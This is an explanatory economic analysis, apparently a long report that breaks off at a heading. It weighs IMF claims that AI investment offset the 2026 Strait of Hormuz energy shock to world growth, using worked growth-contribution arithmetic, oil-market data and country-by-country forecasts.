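Georgieva said on 12 October that AI could add 0.5 to 1 percentage point to growth in Asia's advanced economies and 0.2 to 0.8 points in its emerging ones. Reuters connected both ranges to the investment shock she had described, which makes them look like estimates of the construction boom's effect. *IMF总裁格奥尔基耶娃：人工智能可使亚洲经济增长率提高0.5至1个百分点*, from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, instead describes the investment shock as the first wave of AI's effects and presents the ranges separately, as effects of AI in general.

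The second version is much more likely to be right. Georgieva repeated the range for advanced Asia the same day at the launch of an IMF book about the region. According to AsiaOne's *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem* (2026), she said that countries able to capture the productivity gains would "more than offset the demographic pressure". The book looks ahead to 2050, by which time China, Japan and South Korea could lose nearly 25% of their working population, and a few years of data center construction wouldn't make up for that loss.

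Krishna Srinivasan, who directs the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department, had already explained the numbers in September. In *Asia's New Growth Challenge*, which he co-edited, Srinivasan (2026) wrote that AI could raise growth by up to 1 percentage point a year in Asian countries with skilled workers and strong institutions, "relative to a no-AI baseline". For Asia as a whole, he gave a range of 0.2 to 1 point from "productivity gains from AI and related technologies", which matches Georgieva's two ranges combined. By comparison, he expected a shrinking population to subtract about 0.3 points a year from growth by 2050. In an interview with Yicai, he also attributed the 0.2 to 0.8 points for emerging economies to productivity, and cautioned that the IMF had modeled those figures from limited data.

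So the ranges are older than both the October WEO and the IMF's Asia-Pacific outlook of 15 October, in which the IMF treated the boom partly as a danger. AsiaOne's *IMF warns of slowing Asian growth, spillover from rising yields* (2026) listed a potential correction in AI among the risks in that outlook.

Srinivasan didn't name the model behind his estimates. It may be the overlapping generations model in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida 2026), which examines which Asian countries adopt AI first. The model follows people of different ages as they work, save and retire, so it can combine the effects of AI with those of aging. In the model, advanced economies adopt AI early and grow faster at once. Emerging economies adopt it later, and their growth slows at first because AI investment elsewhere makes borrowing more expensive. If Georgieva's range for emerging Asia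 comes from this model, the range can't apply to 2026, because AI would still be slowing growth in many of those countries.

### Is there a figure for the whole world?

The IMF has also estimated how much AI could add to growth through productivity. At the 2025 annual meetings, Georgieva said that AI would add between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points to global growth (China Daily, 2025). In March 2026 she gave only the upper figure, saying in *Shaping Asia's Future* that AI could raise annual growth by up to 0.8 points, depending on how it affected productivity and interacted with labor (Georgieva, 2026). Her later estimate of about half a point a year for a decade falls within the 2025 range. Because the top of that range is eight times the bottom, it is better read as a statement of uncertainty than as a forecast.

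A figure for investment would be much easier to calculate, because the spending has already happened or is in company budgets. IMF staff made a harder calculation for the energy shock, estimating that closing the Strait of Hormuz would have cut world growth in 2026 by 0.9 percentage points if nobody had found other supplies, according to Xinhua. Xinhua's report gives no equivalent figure for AI. The WEO also has a chart that splits inflation into its drivers, but none of its chart or table titles suggests a similar breakdown of growth.

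### How to calculate a contribution to growth

The standard formula has the same form as the one for trade growth:

contribution to growth = share of last year's GDP × real growth rate

If restaurants make up 4% of a country's GDP and their output rises by 5%, they contribute 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth (4% × 5%). The contributions of all parts of the economy add up to the total growth rate. AI investment matters to that total because even a small part of the economy can contribute a lot if it grows fast enough.

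World output is roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates. If, for example, AI investment was $600 billion last year, or 0.5% of that output, and grows by 50% in real terms this year, it contributes 0.25 percentage points to global growth. If the world economy grows by 3%, AI investment accounts for a twelfth of that growth.

If spending on AI had risen by 80% and prices by 20%, real spending would have risen by 50%, because 1.8 divided by 1.2 is 1.5.

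The same method can be applied roughly to the actual figures. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to increase spending by up to $330 billion, nearly 0.3% of world output. If prices rose by 20%, the real increase would be about $207 billion and the contribution about 0.17 points. The companies' plans are only a rough measure of AI investment, but on this basis its direct contribution to world growth in 2026 is probably a few tenths of a point. That is a small part of the 3.1% total, though large for four companies.

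### What happens with PPP weights

The IMF's headline figure weights countries by purchasing power parity (PPP), which gives rich countries less weight than market exchange rates would and so reduces the measured contribution of an AI boom concentrated there. American companies do much of the AI spending, but much of the hardware comes from Asia, where prices are lower.

In the example above, AI investment rises by $300 billion. Suppose 40% of the increase is output from the United States and 60% from Asia, and that a dollar of output in those Asian economies counts as two dollars at PPP. World output at PPP is about $210 trillion.

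| | At market exchange rates | At PPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World output last year | $120 trillion | $210 trillion |
| Extra output in the United States | $120 billion | $120 billion |
| Extra output in Asia | $180 billion | $360 billion |
| Total extra output | $300 billion | $480 billion |
| Contribution to world growth | 0.25 points | 0.23 points |

AI investment's contribution to growth hardly changes between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity (PPP). If Americans had produced everything themselves, it would still be 0.25 percentage points at market exchange rates but only 0.14 at PPP. Imports therefore raise the measured contribution in the IMF's headline number, which uses PPP weights, even though they lower it in US statistics.

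### Following the value of Korean and Taiwanese exports

The calculation above depends on knowing where the hardware's value originates. The WEO chart "Value-Added Spillovers from Technology Exports from Korea and Taiwan Province of China" covers part of this question. (Taiwan Province of China is the IMF's name for Taiwan.) Value added is the value of a firm's output minus what it paid other firms for inputs. It goes to wages, profits and taxes, and adding it up across a country gives GDP.

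Economists usually trace value added with an input-output table, a large grid of what each industry in each country buys from every other industry. Suppose the table shows that Taiwan's server makers buy 25 cents of Korean chips, 10 cents of Japanese materials and 5 cents of American designs for every dollar of servers they sell. Korean chipmakers, in turn, spend 10 cents of every dollar on Japanese chemicals and 10 cents on American equipment. If Taiwan exports $100 of servers, the value spreads like this:

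| Economy | Sales to Taiwan's server makers | Sales to Korea's chipmakers | Value added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | | | $60.00 |
| South Korea | $25.00 | | $20.00 |
| Japan | $10.00 | $2.50 | $12.50 |
| United States | $5.00 | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| Total | | | $100.00 |

Customs officers record $100 of Taiwanese exports, but $40 of the value comes from other economies, including $20 from economies other than Korea. The Japanese chemical maker gains from the American data center even if it has never sold anything to Taiwan or an AI company.

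A real supply chain has many more links, so economists do the whole calculation at once:

value added = v × (1 + A + A² + A³ + …) × exports

Here A is the grid of purchases per dollar of sales, and v is the fraction of its sales that each industry keeps as value added. The 1 stands for the exports, A for the inputs that exporters buy, A² for the inputs that their suppliers buy, and so on. The terms get smaller because every firm keeps part of what it receives.

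AMRO, which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and Korea, uses this kind of table in its *ASEAN+3 Regional Economic Outlook 2026* to sort Asian exports by how they fit into supply chains. Some value crosses a border once, in a product that the importing country uses itself. The rest moves through longer chains. An exporter has a "backward" link if it uses foreign inputs and a "forward" link if foreign firms put its products into their own exports. In the example, Taiwan's servers have backward links to Korea, and Korea's chips have a forward link to Taiwan.

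This method has two weaknesses that matter for AI. The purchases in the table are industry-wide averages from past years, and AMRO's data end in 2024. A 2026 AI server, with its very expensive processors and memory, may have a different mix of suppliers from the average electronic product in 2024. "Technology" can also be a broad category. In slides published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, IMF staff count all of customs chapter 85 as technology exports, including phones, batteries and hair dryers. If staff used the same definition for the WEO chart, the chart covers much more than AI hardware.

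### Contribution or cause?

A statement such as "AI investment added half a point to US growth" can mean three things. It may refer to the gross contribution, which is the formula's result for AI investment alone. It may refer to the net contribution, after subtracting imports. Or it may be a causal claim that growth would have been half a point lower without AI investment.

Suppose AI investment rises by $100 billion in a US economy of $30 trillion, and $60 billion of the increase is spent on imports. Suppose also that half of the American workers, land and equipment used for the investment would otherwise have gone to other projects.

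| Measure | Extra US output | Effect on US growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gross contribution | $100 billion | 0.33 points |
| Net contribution | $40 billion | 0.13 points |
| Causal effect | $20 billion | 0.07 points |

Statisticians can measure the gross contribution fairly well, once they agree on what counts as AI. The net contribution, which subtracts imports, is harder to measure because customs data don't record which chips end up in data centers. In describing the US outlook, IMF staff said that technology-related business investment was supporting the economy "net of its large import content", according to 后's translation of the WEO, but the passage doesn't quantify the support.

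Nobody can observe the causal effect directly, because that would require comparing the actual economy with one in which the boom never happened. Without the boom, builders and investors might have turned to other projects. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, might have cut interest rates to support a weaker economy, which would have encouraged other investment. Economists need a model to estimate these responses, and their estimates depend on the model's assumptions about unemployment, interest rates and how easily people change jobs.

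The causal effect can also be larger than the net contribution, because the net contribution leaves out the wealth effect of higher share prices. In South Korea, the labor and capital have worse alternative uses, because a memory chip factory can't switch to building houses. Some of its chips could have gone into phones and laptops instead of servers, but when the factory produces more because of AI, most of the increase is probably a real gain.

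The formula alone can't confirm Georgieva's causal claim, however precise the spending data are.

Comparing growth with earlier forecasts gives some evidence of what caused it, without a full model. The four top AI hardware exporters beat the IMF's first-quarter growth forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points, according to Axios. South Korea grew at an annualized rate of 7.5% (the rate if a quarter's growth continued for a year), while the IMF had expected 1.8%. South Korea imports most of its energy, so a gap this large during an energy shock is hard to explain without the demand for chips.

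But these four economies produce only about 4% of world output at PPP. If they grew 4.4 percentage points faster than expected, that would add just under 0.2 points to world growth, less than the shortfall elsewhere subtracted. The comparison also leaves out any growth from AI that the IMF had already expected, and the effects of AI in the United States and China, which are part of "the rest of the world" here.

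### Three estimates for the United States

Outside economists have published estimates of AI's contribution to US growth in 2025, and they range from nearly everything to nearly nothing.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated in September 2025 that investment in information processing equipment and software had accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of that year. Those categories made up only 4% of GDP. The rest of the economy had grown at an annual rate of 0.1%. The 92% figure does not subtract imports.

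In January 2026, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment accounted for 39% of growth in the first nine months of 2025, or just under 1 percentage point. They added research and development and data center construction to Furman's categories and also measured the gross contribution.

Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, said in early 2026 that AI investment had added "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, mainly because so much of the equipment was imported.

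The first two estimates differ by only about half a percentage point of growth. US GDP grew at an annual rate of about 1.6% in the first half of 2025, and 92% of that is roughly 1.5 points, compared with about 1 point in the St. Louis estimate. The percentages are so far apart mainly because growth was much faster in the third quarter, which Furman's calculation doesn't cover. A share of growth becomes almost meaningless when total growth is very low. The IMF reported in April that US growth had slowed to an annualized 0.5% in the fourth quarter of 2025, partly because of a government shutdown, although technology spending was still expanding strongly. If that spending had contributed 0.6 points, its share of growth would have been 120%.

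Both gross estimates probably overstate AI's contribution, because they include ordinary office computers and payroll software. The BIS's narrower measure was 0.8% of US GDP, a fifth of the share in Furman's categories. The first-half figures may also include computers that companies bought early to avoid new tariffs.

Furman suggested that without AI, US interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and that growth in other sectors might then have made up about half of the lost growth. This rough guess implies a causal effect of around 0.7 or 0.8 points at an annual rate, before any deduction for imports.

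Hatzius's estimate is a serious objection to the idea that AI investment kept the US economy growing in 2025, but a much weaker one to Georgieva's claim, because imports and exports cancel out in the world total. For world growth, the larger uncertainty is how many of the workers, factories and dollars behind the boom would have been productive elsewhere.

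## How far did AI investment offset the energy shock?

IMF staff estimated that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz reduced world growth in 2026 by about 0.3 percentage points, Xinhua reported. AI investment probably added a few tenths of a point directly, so the two effects are similar in size and Georgieva's description of opposing forces is plausible. But the closure would have reduced growth by 0.9 points if producers and buyers hadn't adapted. Rerouted oil, extra production, stored oil and economies that need less oil prevented 0.6 points of that loss, twice the 0.3 points left for AI investment to offset.

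### The war and the price of oil

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran responded by restricting shipping through the strait, according to Claims Journal's *World Absorbs Historic Iran War Oil Supply Loss* (2026). The closure cut off about 20 million barrels a day of crude oil and refined fuels, a fifth of world consumption, according to *The Oil Market Absorbed the War Shock, but Buffers Are Running Low* (2026), an IMF blog post reprinted by IPS. World oil supply fell by 10.1 million barrels a day in March, to 97 million. Oil & Gas Journal (2026) reported that the International Energy Agency (IEA) called this the largest disruption in history.

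By the end of May, more than 1.1 billion barrels of crude had failed to reach the market. ANI's *Oil Market Absorbs War Shock, But Stocks Run Thin* (2026), which summarizes the same blog post, adds that this shortfall was larger than those at the same stage of the 1973 oil shock, the Iran–Iraq war and the Gulf War.

Yet oil didn't become as expensive as many people had feared. After an initial spike, the price settled between $90 and $100 a barrel, compared with an average of about $68 in 2025. The World Bank (2026) found that when geopolitical events reduce oil production by 1%, prices rise by 11.5% on average. Production fell by more than 9% in March, which by that rule would have doubled the price to around $140. The rule may not hold for such a large disruption, but the gap suggests that something unusual limited the increase.

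The rule works better over the whole year. The IEA's July *Oil Market Report* (2026) forecast that supply would fall by 3.7 million barrels a day in 2026, or 3.5%, which under the rule implies a price rise of 40%. The IMF's October assumption of $95.74 a barrel is about 41% above the 2025 average. The close match is partly luck, because the IEA's forecast depended on a quick end to renewed fighting.

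Energy prices fell early in the summer after the United States and Iran agreed on a framework to reopen the strait. They rebounded when the short truce ended, and by October oil cost more than $100 a barrel.

### How expensive energy slows growth

Suppose a household spends $200 a month on gasoline and heating, and those prices rise by 25%. If it uses the same amount of energy, it pays $50 more and has to save less or buy less of something else. If it gives up a $50 restaurant meal, the restaurant loses that sale even though it uses little energy.

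Companies also face higher costs. A trucking firm can charge more, accept a lower profit or make fewer trips, and each choice leaves someone with less to spend. Some of the extra costs in 2026 had little to do with fuel prices. *How the War in the Middle East Is Affecting Energy* describes higher freight and insurance costs, longer delivery times and disrupted air traffic around the Gulf. About a third of fertilizer shipments normally pass through the strait, so the closure affected farmers too.

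When oil prices rise, a country that imports its oil sends more money abroad. Importing 1 million barrels a day costs about $25 billion a year at $68 a barrel and $35 billion at $95.74. If the country's GDP is $1 trillion, the additional $10 billion is 1% of its output. To pay for it, the country has to export more, import less of other things or borrow. Its currency may also weaken, which makes its other imports more expensive.

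The world's oil bill rises by roughly $950 billion in 2026, based on the IEA's supply figures. That is nearly three times the $330 billion by which Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to increase their spending. But most of the $950 billion, like the extra money paid for chips, is a transfer from buyers to sellers, so the effect on world GDP is much smaller than the increase in the bill.

Gulf producers that can't ship their oil don't benefit from the higher price, and the oil they stop producing directly reduces their GDP. The IMF expects the economies of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by 11% to 17% in 2026, according to IANS's *IMF sees Gulf economies shrink in 2026 as Hormuz closure bites* (2026).

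### The IMF's forecasts for 2026

The IMF published four main forecasts of world growth in 2026 between January and October, and they stayed within a narrow range.

| Published | World growth in 2026 | What the IMF assumed about the war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | 3.3% | No war |
| April | 3.1% | Disruptions fade by the middle of 2026 |
| July | 3.0% | The strait reopens in July |
| October | 3.1% | The strait reopens in March 2027 |

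In January, the IMF raised its forecast by 0.2 points, mostly because of better prospects in the United States and China. World growth had reached an annualized 3.9% in the last quarter of 2025, according to the IMF's April WEO. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said that "we were looking to upgrade our projections" again before the war stopped that momentum, according to the IMF's *3Q World Economic Outlook* (2026). So 3.3% is probably lower than what the IMF would have forecast in April without a war.

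The April forecast assumed a short war and an average oil price of $82 a barrel, 21.4% higher than in 2025, according to JM Financial Services' *IMF expects energy commodity prices expected to rise by 19% in 2026* (2026). IMF staff based the oil price assumption on futures prices (prices agreed for later delivery) as of 10 March.

The IMF also published two worse scenarios. In the adverse scenario, which started from market conditions near the end of March, growth fell to 2.5%. In the severe scenario, energy disruptions lasted into 2027, people lost confidence that inflation would come back down, and borrowing became harder. World growth fell to about 2% in both 2026 and 2027, which the IMF considered close to a global recession.

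| | April forecast | Adverse scenario | Severe scenario | October forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World growth in 2026 | 3.1% | 2.5% | about 2% | 3.1% |
| World inflation in 2026 | 4.4% | 5.4% | nearly 6% | 4.7% |
| Energy disruption | Fades by mid-2026 | Late-March market conditions | Continues into 2027 | Continues into 2027 |

The disruption has lasted as long as in the severe scenario, and the IMF's October oil price assumption is 17% higher than its April one. Yet its October growth forecast is the same as in the short-war forecast, and Lawder noted that it was about even with the most optimistic April scenario.

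Besides a long closure, the severe scenario included a loss of confidence in money and credit markets, which mostly didn't happen. IMF staff wrote in the WEO that investors stayed calm about the war partly because of the technology boom. AI may therefore have helped in a way that estimates of data center spending don't include. If enthusiasm about AI kept share prices high and loans cheap, it also supported companies that have nothing to do with AI. That benefit depends on investors' mood and could disappear quickly.

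### How the oil market adapted

About 12 million barrels of crude a day did not reach buyers between March and May. The IMF's blog post roughly estimates how the world managed without them.

| What made up for the missing oil | Barrels a day |
| --- | --- |
| Surplus production from before the war | about 2 million |
| Extra production outside the Gulf | nearly 2 million |
| Oil from storage | about 4 million |
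| Lower demand (the remainder) | about 4 million |
| Total | about 12 million |

The table leaves out oil that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates rerouted through pipelines and other ports, because it still reached buyers. The table also probably understates the fall in demand. IMF staff said that lower demand accounted for most of the adjustment, and the 1.1 billion barrels don't include refined fuels.

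The prewar oil surplus was good luck, because the same closure in a tight market would have done much more damage, with or without an AI boom. An IEA commentary, using forecasts made just before the war, put the surplus even higher, at 3.7 million barrels a day for 2026 as a whole. For a year, producers had been pumping more oil than the world used, and 8.2 billion barrels were in storage.

The extra production came mainly from the United States, Venezuela, Guyana and Russia. The shock raised prices, which encouraged some of the production that helped offset it.

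Lower demand helped hold down the price of oil, but it didn't always protect GDP. Some power companies in Asia switched from oil and gas to coal and renewables and could produce as much electricity as before. But when an airline cancels flights or a factory closes for a week, output falls along with oil use.

A lower oil intensity means that an economy consistently uses less oil per unit of output, because it has more efficient cars, for example, or more service industries. In 2025 the world used roughly a third of a barrel for every $1,000 of output. A price rise of $28 a barrel therefore costs about $9 per $1,000 of output, compared with $28 if the world needed a full barrel.

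Governments also helped households and companies pay for energy. If a government pays $30 of the household's extra $50, the restaurant loses only $20 of sales. But the government usually borrows the money, so taxpayers pay later. IMF staff want this support to be temporary and limited to people who need it most, because subsidized customers have less reason to save fuel.

Xinhua's report doesn't list government support among the reasons the damage shrank from 0.9 to 0.3 points. Government support may have offset some of the remaining 0.3 points, so AI investment wasn't necessarily responsible for that whole offset.

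### Is 0.3 points a realistic estimate of the damage?

The IMF's estimate seems low. It expects the economies of the Middle East and Central Asia to shrink by 0.3% in 2026, after growing by 3.7% in 2025. The region produces about 7.5% of world output at PPP, so its 4-point slowdown alone takes 0.3 points off world growth. If the strait's closure caused most of that slowdown, the IMF's estimate implies that the rest of the world lost almost nothing overall.

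That could be true if energy exporters elsewhere gained about as much as importers lost. But the IMF's rule of thumb suggests a bigger loss: a lasting 10% rise in energy prices reduces world output by up to 0.2% (Nigerian NewsDirect, 2026). If all energy prices rose by 41%, as the IMF assumes for oil, output would fall by up to 0.8%. That is a maximum, and natural gas and coal prices may have moved differently, so the rule is consistent with the 0.3-point estimate, but the true figure could be twice as high.

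By the same regional arithmetic, the Middle East and Central Asia account for 0.3 points of the 0.4-point fall in world growth between 2025 and 2026. Growth in the rest of the world slips only from about 3.5% to 3.4%. To keep world growth near 3%, AI investment needed to help the rest of the world absorb higher energy prices. It didn't need to rescue the Gulf economies, and couldn't have done so.

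### What the forecast revisions can tell us about AI

A forecast revision shows how much the IMF's expectations have changed. Suppose the IMF expected in January that AI investment would add 0.4 percentage points to world growth in 2026, and later found that it was adding 0.5. The forecast would rise by 0.1 points, a fifth of AI's total contribution. The January forecast already included strong technology investment, so comparing later forecasts with it can't show how much AI contributes in total.

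The comparison still gives some evidence of whether AI did better than expected. The October forecast is 0.2 points below January's, so if the closure took away 0.3 points, other news must have added 0.1. But the IMF had been about to raise its forecast before the war, and that upgrade could explain the whole 0.1. This leaves little or no room for a better-than-expected contribution from AI, unless the closure did more damage than the IMF estimated.

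The period from April to October offers better evidence that AI investment offset some of the shock. The IMF cut its 2026 growth forecast for the Middle East and Central Asia by 2.2 points, which subtracts about 0.16 points from world growth. It also raised its oil price assumption by 17%, which by the rule of thumb could reduce world output by up to 0.3%. Its forecast for world growth was still 3.1%, so improvements elsewhere must have added at least 0.16 points, and perhaps about twice that.

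AI explains some of this improvement. Lawder reported that AI investment had led to forecast upgrades for the economies building AI platforms and especially for hardware suppliers, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. One summary of the WEO puts South Korea's forecast at 3.3% and attributes it to strong foreign demand for semiconductors.

Other changes are harder to connect with AI. The IMF's 2026 forecasts for the euro area and the United States, where much of the building takes place, were the same in October as in April. Britain's forecast rose by half a point, although it is not a major exporter of AI hardware. India was also growing faster than expected, which IMF staff attributed to resilient domestic demand and strong service industries. India produces more than 8% of world output at PPP and South Korea less than 2%, so a half-point upgrade for India adds more to world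 growth than a two-point upgrade for South Korea.

A large, unexpected rise in AI investment since April should have shown up in the US forecast, which is unchanged, because the United States exports more energy than it imports and IMF staff said the war had a limited direct effect on it. Extra AI investment might still have offset weaker spending by drivers and homeowners.

The revisions in July and October were only a tenth of a point each, so they are easy to overinterpret. Because the forecasts are rounded, 3.0% could mean anything from 2.95% to 3.05%, and the October upgrade could be close to zero or close to 0.2 points. The July cut may also have come mostly from the Middle East, where the IMF lowered its growth forecast to 0.7% that month (Fitzgerald, 2026, *IMF cuts Middle East growth forecast to 0.7% after Hormuz closure*). If that figure covers the same countries as the April forecast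 of 1.9%, the drop would account for about 0.09 points, or nearly the whole cut.

Comparing successive forecasts doesn't isolate the effect of the AI boom, because the war, the oil price and other conditions also changed between forecasts. Isolating it would require running a model with and without the boom.

### Why shortages do more damage than fear

Oil prices can rise because supply has been disrupted or because buyers fear it soon will be. IMF staff found that price rises caused by physical disruptions damage the economy more, and for longer, than those caused by geopolitical risk.

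Suppose an attack on a tanker raises the price of oil from $70 to $80, but every other cargo arrives on time. Refineries keep running, and the price may fall back within days if no more attacks follow. If instead 10% of the oil never arrives, someone has to use less of it, even if traders stay calm. Factories may close and may lose some customers permanently.

IMF staff study these differences in the October WEO's special feature on commodities, partly with a vector autoregression (VAR), a statistical model that predicts each of several variables from the recent past of all of them. Whatever the model fails to predict is a "shock". Economists then have to decide what caused each shock, for example by looking at which prices moved together that day.

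IMF staff also measured how consumer prices and unemployment responded to oil and gas shocks, with a method called local projections. In simplified form, the equation for unemployment is:

change in unemployment after h months = b(h) × size of the shock + other influences

Economists estimate the equation separately for each month h after the shock, so the values of b(h) trace the typical effect over time. The effect is lasting if b(h) stays well away from zero when h is large. The method shows average effects in past episodes, most of which were much smaller than the 2026 disruption.

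The 2026 shock is mainly physical, so the finding suggests its effects will outlast the closure. The IMF estimated in July that a significant share of oil shipments would take two to three months to resume after the strait fully reopened. Wells that stay shut for a long time may never return to full production. Natural gas takes longer because gas facilities are more complicated to restart.

If energy remains scarce through much of 2027 and AI investment stops rising, the damage will continue after AI's boost to growth has ended.

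### Using up the world's oil reserves

Each barrel of stored oil can replace missing supply only once. According to the August edition of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026), world stocks fell by 410 million barrels between the end of February and the end of July, or 2.7 million a day, to just under 7.9 billion barrels.

Stocks fell less than the IMF had feared. The National (2026) reported that in June the IMF expected them to fall to about 7.5 billion barrels by July. The brief truce probably helped, since stocks recovered a little in June.

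If the world kept drawing 2.7 million barrels a day from oil stocks until March 2027, when the IMF assumes the strait will reopen, stocks would fall by another 570 million barrels, to around 7.3 billion. In August, the IEA expected the market to return to surplus toward the end of 2026, but the longer closure the IMF now assumes makes this less likely.

Much of the 7.3 billion barrels in stock isn't available, because pipelines need oil in them to work and refineries need a minimum amount in their tanks. IMF staff warned in October that stocks were falling toward levels at which prices could jump. The IEA's 32 member countries had agreed in March to release 400 million barrels from emergency reserves, and by June the US strategic reserve was close to its lowest level in four decades.

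Using stored oil to protect economic growth in 2026 may also reduce growth in 2027 or 2028. Companies and governments add to supply when they draw down their stocks, but they will compete with drivers and airlines for oil when they refill them, as the IMF recommends. According to S&P Global, the IMF's July update attributed the limited damage from the war largely to the release of stocks and described that relief as temporary.

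The other adjustments should last longer. Wells in Guyana don't stop producing when the strait reopens, and efficient cars stay efficient.

### AI also needs energy

The AI boom and the energy shock affect each other, so their effects on growth don't simply add up. They are connected mainly through natural gas, because data centers run on electricity, which power companies rarely make from oil. Qatar normally ships large amounts of LNG through the Strait of Hormuz, mostly to Asia, and in countries that import gas, its price often determines the price of electricity.

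A data center that draws 1 gigawatt around the clock uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Generating that in an efficient gas plant takes roughly 1.2 million tonnes of LNG, or about 16 large tanker loads. If the data center is in Asia, it competes with households and factories for that LNG. AI investment can then make the energy shock worse for them, even as it raises measured growth.

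Expensive or scarce gas can also slow AI investment. Much of the data center construction is in the United States, which has plenty of its own gas, so high prices abroad don't threaten it as directly. The hardware supply is more exposed because South Korea and Taiwan import nearly all their fuel, and their chip factories need uninterrupted electricity. A power shortage in either place could delay data centers in the United States.

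The energy shock can also affect AI companies through interest rates. Expensive energy raises inflation, and central banks may respond by keeping borrowing costs high, which would make data centers more expensive to finance.

Georgieva warned that oil and gas reserves were shrinking as the northern winter approached and that "the energy shock is not over", according to The Free Press Journal's *Global Economy Caught Between Oil Shock And AI Investment Boom*. A cold winter with the strait still closed would use up more of the stored fuel that has limited the damage so far. The loss of world growth could then rise from 0.3 points back toward 0.9, and higher electricity prices and interest rates could make data centers harder to build.

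## Which countries gain, and which fall behind?

Countries that sell AI hardware are mostly doing well in 2026, while those that import energy and sell little to the AI industry are mostly losing ground. Having energy to sell has not been enough to ensure growth. The IMF's forecasts range from 10.7% growth in Taiwan, which imports nearly all its fuel, to contractions of more than 10% in four Gulf producers, including Qatar, one of the world's largest gas exporters.

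### Four groups of economies

The table sorts economies by whether they sell more energy than they buy and whether they play a large part in making AI hardware or building data centers. The percentages are IMF forecasts of real growth in 2026.

| | Inside the AI supply chain | Mostly outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy exporters | Malaysia 5.2%, United States 2.3% | Norway, Guyana; Saudi Arabia −3.3% |
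| Energy importers | Taiwan 10.7%, Vietnam 8.4%, China 4.5%, South Korea 3.3%, Thailand 2.1%, Mexico 1.5%, Japan 0.7% | India 7.0%, Britain 1.3%, euro area 1.1%, many low-income countries |

Some placements are approximate. Mexico exports crude oil but spends more on imported gas and gasoline. The euro area includes the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, but AI hardware is a small part of the area's economy.

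**Energy importers in the AI hardware supply chain** pay more for fuel but earn more from hardware. IANS reported that the IMF expects South Korea's growth to rise from 1.1% in 2025 to 3.3% in 2026 because demand for semiconductors "supersedes the negative impact of the war". Taiwan's growth rises from 8.8% to 10.7%. Because these are real growth rates, Taiwan must be producing far more, not just charging higher prices. This qualifies the IMF's finding that prices drove the rise in AI hardware trade.

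The IMF expects Taiwan's growth to fall to 4.3% in 2027, which fits its assumption that the AI boom will moderate.

Thailand and Mexico gain less, partly because they mostly assemble imported parts. RYT9's *IMF&World Bank* (2026) reports that the IMF expects Thailand to grow by 2.1% in 2026 and 2.2% in 2027, and that strong demand for AI products and electronics has helped Asia make up for the energy crisis. According to Thailand Business News' *World Bank raises Thailand's 2026 growth outlook to 2%* (2026), the World Bank raised its forecast by 0.7 points to 2.0% because of AI-linked exports, but warned that floods and weak use of AI at home could limit the benefits.

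The IMF raised its 2026 growth forecast for Mexico to 1.5%, up 0.3 points from July, after growth of only 0.5% in 2025, according to Vanguardia's *El FMI mejora tres décimas el crecimiento económico de México* (2026). El Financiero's *FMI mejora pronóstico de crecimiento de México a 1.5% en 2026* (2026) attributes the higher forecast to an export boom. The IMF expects AI-linked exports to help Mexico grow by 1.8% in 2027, though uncertainty about trade persists.

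Japan sells chipmaking machines and materials, yet the IMF expects its economy to grow by only 0.7%, partly because of its size. An extra $20 billion of output is about 2% of Taiwan's GDP but less than 0.5% of Japan's.

**Energy exporters in the AI supply chain** can gain from both energy sales and AI demand. Igan told Yicai that some energy exporters also had the advantage of belonging to that supply chain. Malaysia fits this description because it exports liquefied natural gas and also packages and tests chips. The United States gains less than its position suggests, because it imports so much of its AI hardware and because the higher oil prices that benefit its oil companies also raise costs for its drivers.

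**Energy exporters outside the chain** benefit if they can deliver. Norway and Guyana sell each barrel for more, which raises their incomes and tax revenue even if real GDP stays the same. Gulf producers are struggling to deliver, and the IMF cut its forecast for Saudi Arabia by 5 points between July and October, Xinhua reported. At her briefing, Tenreyro therefore said that the advantage applies only to energy exporters outside the conflict region, according to ThaiPublica. The IMF expects growth in the Middle East and Central Asia to rebound to 6.3% in 2027 if the Strait of Hormuz reopens as assumed, according to the Associated Press' *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026).

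**Energy importers outside the AI supply chain** have higher energy bills and no new income to pay them. In the euro area, expensive energy and weak consumer confidence are holding growth to 1.1%. Low-income countries in this group face the same price increases with far less money.

### Why is India growing by 7%?

The WEO forecasts that India will grow 7.0% in both 2026 and 2027, even though it imports most of its oil and isn't a major exporter of AI hardware. It attributes this growth to domestic demand and services. An Indian software company or hospital uses little oil for each dollar it earns, and a business that sells to Indian households doesn't depend on American data center budgets. Expensive oil still costs India money, and India might have grown faster without the war.

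India also shows why growth rates alone are a poor way to pick winners. Poorer countries often grow faster because they are adopting technology and building infrastructure that richer countries already have. China's 4.5% growth is far above South Korea's 3.3%, but it is down from 5%, while South Korea's is up by more than 2 points. Emerging and developing economies as a group are slowing from 4.5% to 3.7%. Judged by the change in growth, South Korea is one of the clearest winners in 2026, while India is mostly a country whose growth the two shocks have not disrupted.

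The economies that gain the most are too small to add much to world growth. Taiwan produces about 1% of world output at PPP, so its 10.7% growth adds about 0.1 percentage points to world growth, compared with 0.6 points from India. The pickup in Taiwan's and South Korea's growth since 2025 adds only about 0.05 points.

El Economista's *FMI se muestra moderadamente optimista sobre la economía mundial* (2026) attributed the 0.1-point rise in the global growth forecast between July and October mainly to advanced economies, especially in Asia. Forecasts for Taiwan and South Korea would have had to rise by about 4 points on average to account for the full 0.1 points. Unless the upgrade was mostly due to rounding, other countries must have contributed more than the article suggests.

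### How can 32 countries produce 95% of world growth?

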